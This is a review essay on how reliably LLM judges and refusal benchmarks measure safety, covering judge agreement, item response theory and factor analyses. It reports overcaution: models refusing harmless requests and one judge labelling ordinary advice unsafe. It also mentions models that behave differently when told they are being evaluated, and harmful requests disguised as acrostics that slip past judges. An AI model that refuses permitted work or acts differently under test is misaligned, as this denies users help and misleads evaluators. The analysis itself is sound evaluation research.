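*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* asked six language models to evaluate safety by answering yes or no to whether a response was safe, was helpful, refused the request, gave enough warnings, explained its answer, and handled cultural details appropriately. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses to 300 requests for decisions or advice in regulated areas, such as lending, and to 56 requests involving violence, crime, self-harm and similar topics.

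The table shows how well the six judges agreed on the English responses. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
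| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On the safety of advice, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict. The main outlier was Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The pairwise results, averaged over languages, imply that the other five judges agreed with one another about 93 percent of the time, but their average kappa was about 0.07 because they called nearly everything safe.

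The majority was not clearly right. The judges' prompt listed advice in regulated areas, where bad guidance can have negative consequences, as an example of unsafe content. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have followed that definition more literally than the other judges.

Its verdicts also show that a judge can rate some criteria separately. It called most of the advice unsafe but agreed with the other judges on helpfulness 86 percent of the time. However, safety and helpfulness are fairly easy to tell apart. The study does not report correlations between criteria, which would show whether judges can separate closer pairs, such as safety and warnings. In several cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the response safe. This is almost the opposite of a halo effect, because the problem did not affect even the rating it was most relevant to.

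The researchers conclude that judges are more reliable on overt harm such as violence. But GPT-4o-mini mostly answered overtly harmful requests with refusals or standard disclaimers, and the judges agreed most on the refusal criterion. They could therefore have agreed on safety just by noticing the refusals. Comparing the judges' agreement on only the non-refusals from both groups of requests would show whether they also agree more about harmful content.

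### Consistency under translation and rewording

The researchers also tested whether each judge rated different versions of the same content consistently. They translated the requests and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and had GPT-4o-mini reword each advice response in ten ways. For the safety of advice, alpha across languages ranged from 0.09 for Command A to 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For violence and similar topics, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.80.

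GPT-4o-mini judged its own advice responses and gave every one the same safety verdict in all six languages. The verdicts were perfectly consistent, but alpha is undefined because they did not vary.

After rewording, alpha for the safety of advice ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, because some edits endorsed a candidate more strongly or cut a response to one or two sentences. Shortening can remove an explanation, which may be why alpha for the explanation criterion was lower after rewording (0.24 to 0.47) than after translation (0.63 to 0.97) for the same kind of response.

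### What disagreement between judges can show

If two judges apply the same definition of harm but reach different verdicts on a response, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate. For example, judges that disagree on 20 percent of responses have an average error rate of at least 10 percent, though the disagreement does not show which judge made more errors.

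*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three guard models on responses to harmful questions. Five chat models answered 346 questions, either unaided or with documents that contained the answer, covered the same topic without the answer, or were unrelated. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with them were 0.47 and 0.48. The guards flagged only 14 to 20 percent of responses overall, so these kappas imply that ShieldGemma disagreed with each of the other two on about 14 to 16 percent of responses, which is a lot by comparison.

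The guards' overall flagging rates were similar, but their rates for particular kinds of harm were not.

| Percentage of responses flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault and battery | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
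| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |

Much of this disagreement may come from different definitions. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. None of these policies is aimed at fraud, so it may be applying its own definition correctly when it passes a response about a scam. Low agreement means that the guards cannot all measure the same thing well, but each could still be a good measure of something narrower.

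These differences also affect majority votes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two of the three guards flagged it. ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing for fraud, so in effect both of the other guards had to flag a response.

A language model also checked whether each response matched a reference answer to the harmful question. WildGuard's verdicts agreed with this measure of accuracy about as well (kappa 0.67) as with Llama Guard 3's safety verdicts. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, a measure of harm should agree better with another measure of harm than with a measure of accuracy. But the reference answers in this benchmark contain the harmful information, so accuracy and harm should largely coincide. Accurate answers to harmless questions would better test whether WildGuard can distinguish harm from accuracy.

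The problem extends beyond these three guards. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate positive correlations between several judges' verdicts on the same responses.

### What agreement can hide

Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for their average error rate. Agreement doesn't limit how high that rate can be, because two judges that looked only at whether the model refused would agree perfectly even when both were wrong about harm.

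*Who Judges the Judges?* reports a blind spot that seven judges shared. The benchmark disguises harmful Chinese-language requests in 21 ways, two of which use acrostics, where the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. When the request was to write an acrostic, the judges caught between 0.7 and 13.8 percent of the unsafe responses. Any two judges must therefore have agreed in wrongly calling at least 72 percent of those responses safe. The researchers suggest that spreading the harmful words across lines breaks up the surface patterns that judges rely on, but they did not test this.

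The benchmark's labels rely partly on agreement between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 first labelled each response. When all three agreed, the researchers accepted the label and had experts inspect a random 20 percent of such cases. The experts inspected 40 percent of cases where the vote was two to one and 80 percent where all three labels differed. This is an efficient way to resolve disagreements, but an error shared by all three models would remain in the 80 percent of unanimous cases that experts did not inspect.

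### Harms that occur together

One defense of multi-criteria judges is that real harms often occur together. A response that encourages violence against a minority is both dangerous and discriminatory, so an accurate judge should rate it badly on both criteria. Even an accurate judge's ratings would therefore be somewhat correlated.

Refusals can also create a correlation between harms that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are refusals, which are harmless on every criterion. Of the 300 answers, half contain bad advice and half are discriminatory, independently of each other. Perfectly accurate yes-or-no ratings of the two harms would correlate at 0.41 across all 1,000 responses but would be uncorrelated among the 300 answers.

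As with harm and refusal, the benchmark is human ratings of the same responses. If the judge's ratings of bad advice and discrimination correlate at 0.80 and the human ratings at 0.75, both after correction for measurement error, the judge's correlation mostly reflects a real association. If the human ratings correlate at only 0.30, a halo or other method effect is the likely explanation. Neither the study by Feuer and colleagues nor the study of six safety criteria included such human ratings, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

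Different people should rate discrimination and bad advice, because someone who rates both can also show a halo effect, as the schoolchildren who rated their classmates apparently did. The judge's discrimination ratings should also correlate more strongly with the human ratings of discrimination than with those of bad advice. This comparison is most informative if many responses in the set are bad on only one criterion, such as a courteous reply that recommends a dangerous dose, or sound medical advice that insults the patient's ethnic group.

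## What benchmarks of refusal measure

A benchmark of refusal sends a model several hundred harmful requests, has a judge decide which responses are acceptable, and reports the share that passed. This score may mix several properties or measure something other than refusal. Researchers can investigate this without new human labels by looking at which models pass on which requests. They analyze these results with item response theory and factor analysis, which psychologists developed for tests of people.

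### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory treats each request as a test item and each model as a test-taker. Each model has an ability, θ, and each item has two properties. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. In the two-parameter version of the theory, the probability that a model passes an item is:

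P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, then a(θ − b) is 1 for a model with an ability of 1, so its chance of passing is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. A model with an ability of 0 has a 27 percent chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 56 and 44 percent, and a pass would be only weak evidence of higher ability.

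A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the table of passes and failures. The estimated abilities can differ widely between models with similar pass rates. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models had pass rates above 95 percent, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

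Spagliardi and colleagues call θ "latent safety ability", but in the formula it is just whatever makes a model pass more items. On a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything will get the highest θ. Judges' mistakes also affect the estimates, because a judge that passes some harmful answers gives even the weakest models a chance of passing. A three-parameter version of the formula accounts for this by adding a minimum probability of passing.

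### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis is used to find the smallest number of latent factors that could have produced the correlations between several scores. Each score has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are linked. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two scores should equal the product of their loadings.

Suppose four benchmarks each load at 0.8 on a single factor. Every pair should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the first two and the last two each correlate at 0.64, but every other pair correlates at only 0.10, no set of loadings on one factor can reproduce the correlations, though two factors can. Researchers name the factors after seeing which scores load on them, so the names are interpretations.

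### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models that had a valid score for every item they kept.

| Benchmark | A model passes by | Judge | Factor |
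|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
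| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | String matching | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. A single safety ability therefore describes these benchmarks poorly.

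The case for a third factor is weaker. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors each rest on only two benchmarks, so each reflects little more than a single moderate correlation (0.52 and 0.58). A standard comparison with random data supported three factors in one version and two in another. When the researchers analysed individual items instead of benchmark abilities, a criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two dimensions. They regard the existence of at least two abilities as the robust result.

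### Strictness or recognition of harm

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, which is strong convergent validity. But both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that several models had refused. Models that scored well on HarmBench therefore tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

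The negative correlations suggest that models differ more in strictness than in how well they recognise harm, which is why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factor refusal strictness. A stricter model would refuse more of both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. A model that was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would refuse more of HarmBench but answer more of OR-Bench-Hard, so the correlations would be positive if models differed mainly in recognition.

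Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much they outweigh them. After conversion with the function z, a model's pass rate is d′/2 − c on harmful requests and d′/2 + c on harmless ones. Here d′ is how well the model separates the two kinds of request, and c is lower for stricter models. If d′ and c vary independently across models, and r is the correlation between the two converted pass rates, then:

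share of variance due to strictness = (1 − r) / 2

Correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 give shares of about 84 and 89 percent. These shares are only illustrative, because the calculation treats abilities as converted pass rates and assumes that a model has the same d′ and c on both benchmarks.

OR-Bench-Hard may also exaggerate the role of strictness, because choosing requests that several models had refused favours those on which strictness matters.

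Models also differ in recognition. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave ten models the same 850 requests, and the models' average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that caution alone can raise measured ability. To imitate models that behave differently under test, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69, enough to raise the chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50 to 84 percent. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the instruction also affected recognition of harm. On a benchmark with only harmful requests, the change would appear as an improvement either way.

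Models that refuse more harmful requests do not necessarily refuse more harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared how often 72 models carried out harmful instructions with how often they refused harmless ones. The two rates had a rank correlation of −0.099, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study concludes that the safest models did not achieve their results by refusing indiscriminately.

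The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. In the formula above, a correlation of zero means that strictness and recognition contribute equally, not that strictness has no effect. The models also refused only 11.9 percent of the harmless instructions on average, which leaves less variation to correlate. These instructions were probably easier to recognise as harmless than those in OR-Bench-Hard. Whether a trade-off appears therefore depends partly on the benchmark's harmless items.

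The opposing directions also cause problems when evaluators average benchmarks into a single score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tested how well 25 selected items could reproduce the full ranking of models. The rank correlation was 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks pointed the same way, the correlation rose to 0.96.

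The reversed score is more consistent, but it rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness precisely but is a bad measure of safety. Evaluators who care about both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance would do better to report them separately, as the researchers recommend.

### Factors that match the scoring method

The three factors could partly be method effects, because the benchmarks group largely by type of judge. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal strictness factor, and string matching scored both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor. The two remaining benchmarks, which used a classifier and a text-similarity model, form the truthfulness factor.

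A random division of the eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs would have a 1 in 210 chance of matching these kinds of judge exactly. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the classifier and the similarity model were counted as one kind of judge only after the result was known. Still, the kind of judge explains the groups better than the subject matter does. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both contain harmful requests, so grouping by subject would probably put them with HarmBench rather than with a set of health prompts or a test of truthfulness.

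String matching could create a factor of its own because models phrase refusals differently. A model that declines without a stock phrase would fail on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, while a language-model judge could recognise the refusal. The study's main pool of 169 models includes Llama Guard 4, a guard model that normally returns a safety label. A search for refusal phrases would presumably count that label as compliance, although the label gives the user nothing harmful.

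The name "contextual harm" is also a doubtful fit. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,306 harmful health prompts into 31,920 harmless ones that a model might still refuse. These harmless prompts are the benchmark's main test, which detects refusals by keyword matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 items from the benchmark. In their results, Health-ORSC ability rose with ability on AdvBench, where refusals pass, and did not show the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. These results suggest the 200 items were harmful prompts for which a refusal counted as a pass.

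Scoring method can't fully explain the separation between the contextual harm and refusal strictness factors. The two correlate at 0.65, so the string-matched benchmarks share a good deal of variance with the others. Content could also explain some of the separation. If AdvBench's requests are so plainly harmful that even lenient models refuse them, performance on AdvBench would depend less on strictness.

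The study's appendices vary the number of factors, the extraction method and the item response formula, but every check uses the same judges' verdicts, so the checks do not show whether the factors reflect scoring method. That explanation is an inference from the list of judges, not a finding of the study.

One appendix shows that judges differ greatly in how much noise they add. When the researchers collected responses from the same models again, a median of 2.8 percent of verdicts changed for Do-Not-Answer's classifier, compared with 25 percent for TruthfulQA's similarity model.

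A direct test would score the same responses by both methods and see whether the factors change. This is already possible with a public sample from the leaderboard of OR-Bench, a benchmark by Cui and colleagues. The sample includes full responses from 26 models and verdicts from a search for refusal phrases, so a language model could grade the same responses again.

### HarmBench under a single scoring method

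If the same judges scored every item in a benchmark, differences between judges can't explain why the items separate. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used this kind of within-benchmark analysis to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results on HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard.

Four of the leaderboard's five data sets might measure this tendency, but models passed between 92 and 94 percent of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. The analysis therefore uses the fourth, HarmBench, which had an average pass rate of 67 percent. It covers 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

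The researchers fitted several versions of the item response formula to 80 percent of the passes and failures and used them to predict the rest. They measured error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula assigned to the actual result. Lower values are better. The last column converts log-loss back into a typical value of p.

| Dimensions in the formula | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
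|---|---|---|
| One, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: HarmBench's harm topics | 0.255 | 77% |
| One, copyright items removed | 0.293 | 75% |
| Two: direct and contextual, copyright items removed | 0.278 | 76% |

Three named dimensions predicted the results better than one in all five random splits of the data, so a single dimension isn't enough. Seven dimensions were hardly better than three, so the true number is still unclear.

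The fitting procedure worked poorly for at least one version. The two-parameter formula with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.470, compared with 0.330 for a simpler formula that gives every item the same discrimination. It also fitted the training data worse, which should not happen because the two-parameter formula can reproduce the simpler one by making all the discriminations equal. Three dimensions also beat one under the simpler formula, with a log-loss of 0.263, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty fit. The exact size of the advantage is less certain.

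Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, so passing a copyright item would not show that it tends to refuse.

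Without the copyright items, a second dimension still improved the predictions in every split, but only slightly. Someone ranking models on the remaining requests could reasonably treat them as measuring nearly one thing. The analysis can't show what that thing is, because strictness and recognition of harm would both lead a model to refuse more of these requests.

These results are compatible with the eight-benchmark study, which estimated a single ability for HarmBench. The study's version of HarmBench had 296 items, including 196 direct requests, so it must have left out most of either the contextual or the copyright items. It probably left out the copyright items, which fit least well with the rest.

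### Differential item functioning

A test item has differential item functioning if test-takers from different groups have different chances of passing it despite having the same ability. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball might be easier for pupils who know the rules than for others who are equally good at mathematics. If HarmBench measured only a tendency to refuse, models with the same tendency to refuse should have the same chance of passing an item, whichever company made them.

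Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two developers within each band. For each item, the results from all the bands are combined into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of passes and failures for one developer's models in a band, C and D are the same numbers for the other developer's models, and N is the total. Suppose a band has 8 passes and 2 failures for one developer, and 2 passes and 3 failures for the other. That band alone gives an odds ratio of (8 × 3) / (2 × 2) = 6. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

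When the researchers estimated a single ability for all of HarmBench, the test flagged 13 of the 398 items. At the cutoff they used, chance alone would produce any flags in only about 5 percent of such analyses. When they estimated separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one flag remained. A second statistical method flagged 17 items with the single ability and 2 with separate ones.

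Matching models on a single score can create such flags when the score combines different abilities. Suppose one developer's models are unusually good at withholding copyrighted text but average at refusing other requests. Their copyright results raise their overall score, so the test compares them with models that refuse more of the other requests. The copyright items then look too easy for the developer's models, and the other items look too hard. Matching models separately on each kind of request removes the problem.

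The drop from 13 flags to 1 fits this account, but it could also mean that the separate abilities absorbed real differences between the developers, since each ability comes from the same items that the test then examines. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the developers' models behave alike.

A comparison of closed models with openly available ones flagged no items for differential item functioning, although the closed models passed 77.6 percent of items and the open ones 50.7 percent. Differential item functioning means that models from different groups perform differently on a particular item even after they are matched on ability, so two groups can have very different average pass rates without it.

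The groups are small for this kind of test. With 11 Anthropic models in three bands, the average band has fewer than four. Models from one developer are also related, because they share training methods and data. The full set of 81 includes the same model under different settings, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. Treating such entries as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The eight-benchmark study has a similar weakness, because 36 of its 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

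The results also depend on a strict rule for passing. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score. A response that one judge rated slightly below perfect therefore failed, just as full compliance with a dangerous request did. A more lenient cutoff might change the number of dimensions and the flagged items, as might using HarmBench's own classifier, which the researchers did not try.

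## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by concept and by scoring method

Testing whether a benchmark such as HarmBench measures something different from other benchmarks requires scores for the same models on many benchmarks, covering several concepts and several scoring methods. Benchmark designers seldom collect this evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 35.2 percent compared results with those from similar benchmarks, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In 17.1 percent, language models judged at least some of the responses.

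The review does not report how often papers compared their results with benchmarks that measure other things, which is the comparison needed for evidence of discriminant validity. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers often disagreed. They agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether a paper compared its results with similar benchmarks.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

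*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks for one failure of discriminant validity, in which a safety benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capabilities such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most across the models. This sum, the capabilities score, captured 71 percent of the variance. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

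| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage does not give the answer | −0.37 |
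| Three jailbreak attacks | Resisting harmful requests from HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was 0.675. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability or the computing power used in training.

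Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because more capable models score worse on it. But its correlation with capability is as strong as that of ETHICS, though negative. Rönkkö and Cho's definition uses the absolute value of the correlation, so by that definition WMDP is no more distinct from capability than ETHICS is. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a safety benchmark is good, since a benchmark of random numbers would have one too.

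These correlations describe chat models from 2024 and earlier, and they may depend on which models a study includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment in its original 21 models. Adding 19 models weakened the correlation to −0.16, although the interval around that estimate included a value close to −0.45. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation averaged −0.14.

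The choice of safety score also affects how strongly safety correlates with capability. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), one safety score for eight phone-use agents had a correlation of 0.91 with general capability, while a conditional safety score for the same agents had a correlation of 0.24. Eight agents are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is large.

Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks only with capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used their data to compare nine safety benchmarks with one another. Many of the correlations were very low, but the three jailbreak tests clearly correlated with each other. All three use requests from HarmBench, so their agreement could come from shared material as well as a shared concept.

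### Grouping benchmarks by concept

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models from 31 model families on 56 benchmarks. They counted different scores from one data set, such as refusal and over-refusal on XSTest, as separate benchmarks.

Eight of the 56 benchmarks were dropped because their rankings of the models were unreliable. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the ranking differed from published results because some models did not answer in the required format. In one of these four, bAbI, models were instructed to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero. Of the remaining 48 benchmarks, 17 are capability benchmarks and 31 are safety benchmarks.

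Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by what each paper claimed to measure, giving similar claims the same label. This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour).

Some of these labels are broad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers hazardous knowledge, sycophancy and a set of questions about advanced AI risks. If benchmarks that share such a label correlate weakly, the reason may be the label's breadth rather than a flaw in the benchmarks.

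### Correlations within and between concepts

Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, then averaged the correlations within and between concepts. The average correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks of the same capability concept than between benchmarks of the same safety concept. For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative.

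The capability benchmarks had good convergent validity but poor discriminant validity. When summarisation was excluded, benchmarks for different capability concepts correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks for the same concept. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" were therefore of little use in predicting which benchmarks would rank the models similarly.

Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other safety concepts. But the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04, so this is weak evidence that these benchmarks measure capability.

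Refusals may have distorted some of the scores. Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer on benchmarks with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its score may well understate how many it could answer correctly.

### One shared trait or two separate ones

Two benchmarks might rank models differently because they measure different things, or because each is noisy. Desai and colleagues therefore also examined passes and failures on individual items, using item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one version of the formula with a single trait per model and another with a separate trait for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict results they had held out:

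gain = AUROC with separate traits − AUROC with one shared trait

AUROC here measures how well the formula ranks passes above failures. A gain near zero means one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two traits do.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

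Refusal and over-refusal separated more clearly than any other two concepts. Refusal benchmarks correlated with over-refusal benchmarks at −0.42 on average, the same trade-off that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in their eight benchmarks.

The gain of 0.062 probably overstates how distinct refusal and over-refusal are. In the formula, a higher trait value raises the chance of passing every item. If models differed only in strictness, stricter models would pass more refusal items and fewer over-refusal items, so no single trait could fit both. Separate traits would then predict much better, even though the two benchmarks measured opposite ends of one dimension. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour by reversing those scores before pairing them with capability benchmarks, but they describe no such reversal for over-refusal. The correlation of −0.42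 is better evidence that the two are not exact opposites, though noise in the scores would also pull it towards zero.

### Language-model judging as a method effect

Campbell and Fiske warned that two measures can agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues looked for this first among bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by 0.72 on average. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias must have correlated at 0.28 or less on average.

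This is strong evidence of a method effect, but the method in question is the whole design of a benchmark, and none of these bias benchmarks used a language-model judge. To examine judging, Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and fitted this equation to all the pairs:

correlation = β₀ + β₁ × same format + β₂ × same concept + error

One division of the formats separates multiple choice, free responses that must match a reference answer exactly, and free responses scored by a language model. The other separates language-model judging from all other formats.

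| Division of formats | Coefficient for same format | Coefficient for same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge or no judge | 0.526 | −0.058 |

"Same" is coded as 1 and "different" as 0, so the second row means that, with concept match held constant, the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.526 higher when both or neither use a judge than when only one does. Sharing a concept does not raise the correlation. Desai and colleagues conclude that shared use of a judge predicts similarity between benchmarks better than a shared concept does.

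Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would be misleading. Desai and colleagues used a partial Mantel test, which compares the result with those from many random reorderings of the correlation table. Anthropologists use it for the same reason. For example, *Craniometric Data Supports Demic Diffusion Model for the Spread of Agriculture* uses it to compare skull measurements with geographic distance. The test can give too many false positives, as the mosquito study *Genome-wide SNPs reveal the drivers of gene flow in an urban population* notes. But the p-values for both format coefficients are below 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

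The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. The published lists put 20 benchmarks in the three concepts. Nine of them use a judge, and all nine are refusal benchmarks. Only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, doesn't use a judge. If two benchmarks without a judge count as having the same format, the 190 pairs divide as follows.

| Pair | Same concept | Same format | Number of pairs |
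|---|---|---|---|
| Two judged refusal benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 36 |
| Two reasoning or two comprehension benchmarks | Yes | Yes | 29 |
| One reasoning, one comprehension | No | Yes | 16 |
| Multiple-choice refusal with reasoning or comprehension | No | Yes | 10 |
| Multiple-choice refusal with judged refusal | Yes | No | 9 |
| Judged refusal with reasoning or comprehension | No | No | 90 |

Comparing two judged benchmarks with different concepts would best show whether judging has an effect, but the data include no such pair. The regression estimates therefore come from other pairs, such as a reasoning benchmark and a comprehension benchmark, which count as having different concepts but the same format. Capability benchmarks correlate strongly whatever their label, so these pairs raise the coefficient for format and lower the one for concept, even if judging has no effect.

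The multiple-choice refusal benchmark, one of 20 benchmarks, can determine whether concept seems to matter. In an invented example, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.6, judged refusal benchmarks also correlate with one another at 0.6, and the two groups are uncorrelated. If the multiple-choice benchmark behaves like the other refusal benchmarks, the regression gives 0.27 for format and 0.34 for concept. If it behaves like a capability benchmark, the regression gives 0.6 for format and 0 for concept.

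The published coefficients resemble the second case. The multiple-choice benchmark correlated at about 0.5 with two of the reasoning benchmarks, and a cluster analysis grouped it with other multiple-choice benchmarks. Judges might explain this if they add their own variation to scores on the other nine. But choosing the safe option from a list may also take a different ability from refusing, since a model can recognise the safe option and still comply with a harmful request. The item-level analysis also suggests that the benchmark isn't simply a reasoning test. For the same two pairs, using separate traits improved the predictions by 0.030 and 0.035, more than for most pairs of one safety and one capability benchmark.

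The three-format regression separates format and concept somewhat better, because reasoning benchmarks use both multiple choice and exact matching. Both coefficients are positive, so concept helps predict similarity. But judges still score only refusal benchmarks, so this regression can't isolate the effect of judging either.

Benchmarks that let a model write at length also usually need a judge, so judged benchmarks may correlate because of how models behave when writing freely rather than how judges score the responses. Desai and colleagues partly allow for this by attributing the similarities to benchmark design, which includes the task as well as the scoring. Their discussion of limitations does not mention that judging and refusal overlap almost completely across the benchmarks.

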